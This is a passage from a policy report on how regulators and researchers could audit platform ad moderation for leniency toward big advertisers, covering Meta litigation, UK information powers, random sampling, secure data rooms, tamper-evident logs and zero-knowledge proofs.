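Meta's main way to keep its internal records from the plaintiffs is Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for content that other people provide. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation disputes Meta's claim to this immunity. If a judge accepts Meta's defence early, the plaintiffs may never see the records. The claim about AI tools matters to this defence because Rhode Island can argue that Meta helped to create some of the ads itself.

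The public may learn little from discovery even when it succeeds. Judges often let companies keep commercial documents confidential, and many cases settle before trial. Disputes over documents can also last for years. Apple and Epic are still in one more than five years after their trial. Rhode Island could win its case by proving that Meta misled users about their safety, without proving that Meta favoured advertisers who paid more. But the state has also asked the court to appoint a monitor. A monitor with the right to sample decisions and see account revenue could run most of the tests above, so the wording of the court's order would matter more to an auditor than the size of any penalty.

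### Britain's information powers

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can demand information from online services and require them to run tests while it watches remotely. It can also appoint an outside expert to investigate a company. The company pays, but because Ofcom can choose the expert, this arrangement is closer to Gujarat's reforms than the EU's audits are. The Competition and Markets Authority can demand information and tests from Apple and Google about their app stores, but its main task is to protect competition rather than to find out which harmful apps they tolerate.

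British researchers have no working equivalent of the EU's scheme for access to non-public data, though a law passed in 2025 lets ministers create one. In September 2026, a taskforce set up by Smart Data Research UK concluded that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Some access has been lost, according to the report's lead author (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). X ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle a year later.

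### Samples and secure data rooms

An auditor with a legal right to data can still reach the wrong answer if the operator chooses the cases. An operator asked for 200 violations by large accounts could supply 200 that it handled well. The regulator should first require a numbered list of every decision in the period, including decisions to do nothing, and then draw cases at random. The operator must not be able to change the list after it learns which numbers the regulator drew.

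An operator could leave its most embarrassing accounts off the list it gives auditors. To check for this, an auditor can add up the revenue from every listed account and compare the total with the operator's audited financial statements. If the list adds up to $19 billion and the statements show $20 billion, the operator has to explain the missing $1 billion. The check works best for big spenders, which matter most in a study of leniency, because leaving out even one creates a visible gap.

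Researchers can then examine the sample in a secure data room, a computer system that lets them analyse records without taking copies away. The European Commission's regulation requires such a system to give each researcher their own login, record all access and provide enough computing power for the project. Such a system addresses most concerns about privacy and trade secrets.

If the operator runs the data room, it could use the access logs to see which accounts the researchers suspect. Meta's staff similarly tracked which search terms regulators used most in Japan. A university or public agency should therefore host the data, and the operator should see the logs only after the study, unless there is evidence of misuse. The host should check that published tables don't identify individual advertisers, but it shouldn't be able to block unwelcome conclusions.

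A data room is less useful for testing a policy agent, because the auditor has to run the agent as well as read its records. The data room's host would need a working copy of the agent, its instructions and its tools. If the operator won't let the model leave the operator's systems, the auditor can send cases to it there, mixing the cases with altered revenue figures into many ordinary ones so that the operator can't easily identify the test.

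### What logs and cryptographic proofs can establish

An operator could also alter its records before an auditor arrives. A tamper-evident log makes this detectable. For each decision, the operator's software calculates a short digital fingerprint from the decision's details and the previous fingerprint. The operator sends the latest fingerprint to the regulator every day. If someone later changes a score from 0.97 to 0.94, that entry's fingerprint and all later ones change, so they no longer match the regulator's copies.

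The log protects entries only after the operator has written them. If staff lower the score to 0.94 before recording it, the log will preserve the wrong number. The software should therefore record the classifier's original score automatically, then add any adjustment as a separate entry.

Auditors also can't find unrecorded decisions from the log alone, but they can check it against ads collected elsewhere, such as by volunteers. If the operator has left a random 1% of ads out of the log, checking 300 independently collected ads gives a 95% chance of finding at least one omission (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The chance is lower if the missing ads are of a kind that volunteers seldom see.

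Cryptographic proofs can also show that the operator applied a stated rule, without revealing the rule's details. The operator first gives the regulator a commitment, a kind of sealed digital record of the rule that the operator can't change later. For each decision, it then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the regulator check that the committed rule leads from the recorded score to the recorded action. The regulator learns that the operator used the same threshold for a small shop and a large retailer, but not the threshold or either score, so the proof doesn't help scammers.

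Such a proof would expose an operator that claimed to treat all accounts alike but secretly required a score of 0.50 to act against small accounts and 0.80 to act against large ones. It would not expose an operator that applied 0.50 to everyone but scored large accounts' violations too low, because it confirms only that the operator did the calculation correctly. Checking whether the scores are accurate requires fresh labels.

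An operator might also prove that its rule never used the revenue field. That would be useful, but the model could still infer an account's value from other details. The proof also wouldn't show why the operator chose the threshold. A company that raised everyone's threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 to protect its income could still prove that it applied 0.95 correctly.

Proofs also cover only the steps the operator includes, so they may miss a manager restoring an ad the software removed or an appeals team canceling a strike. The regulator could require either a valid proof or a logged override for every ad that stays up, then compare the overrides for large and small accounts. Proving a classifier's full calculation takes much more computing than running it, so an operator might prove the simple threshold step for every ad and the full calculation for a random sample. The regulator would have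 to choose that sample after the operator had committed to its decisions.
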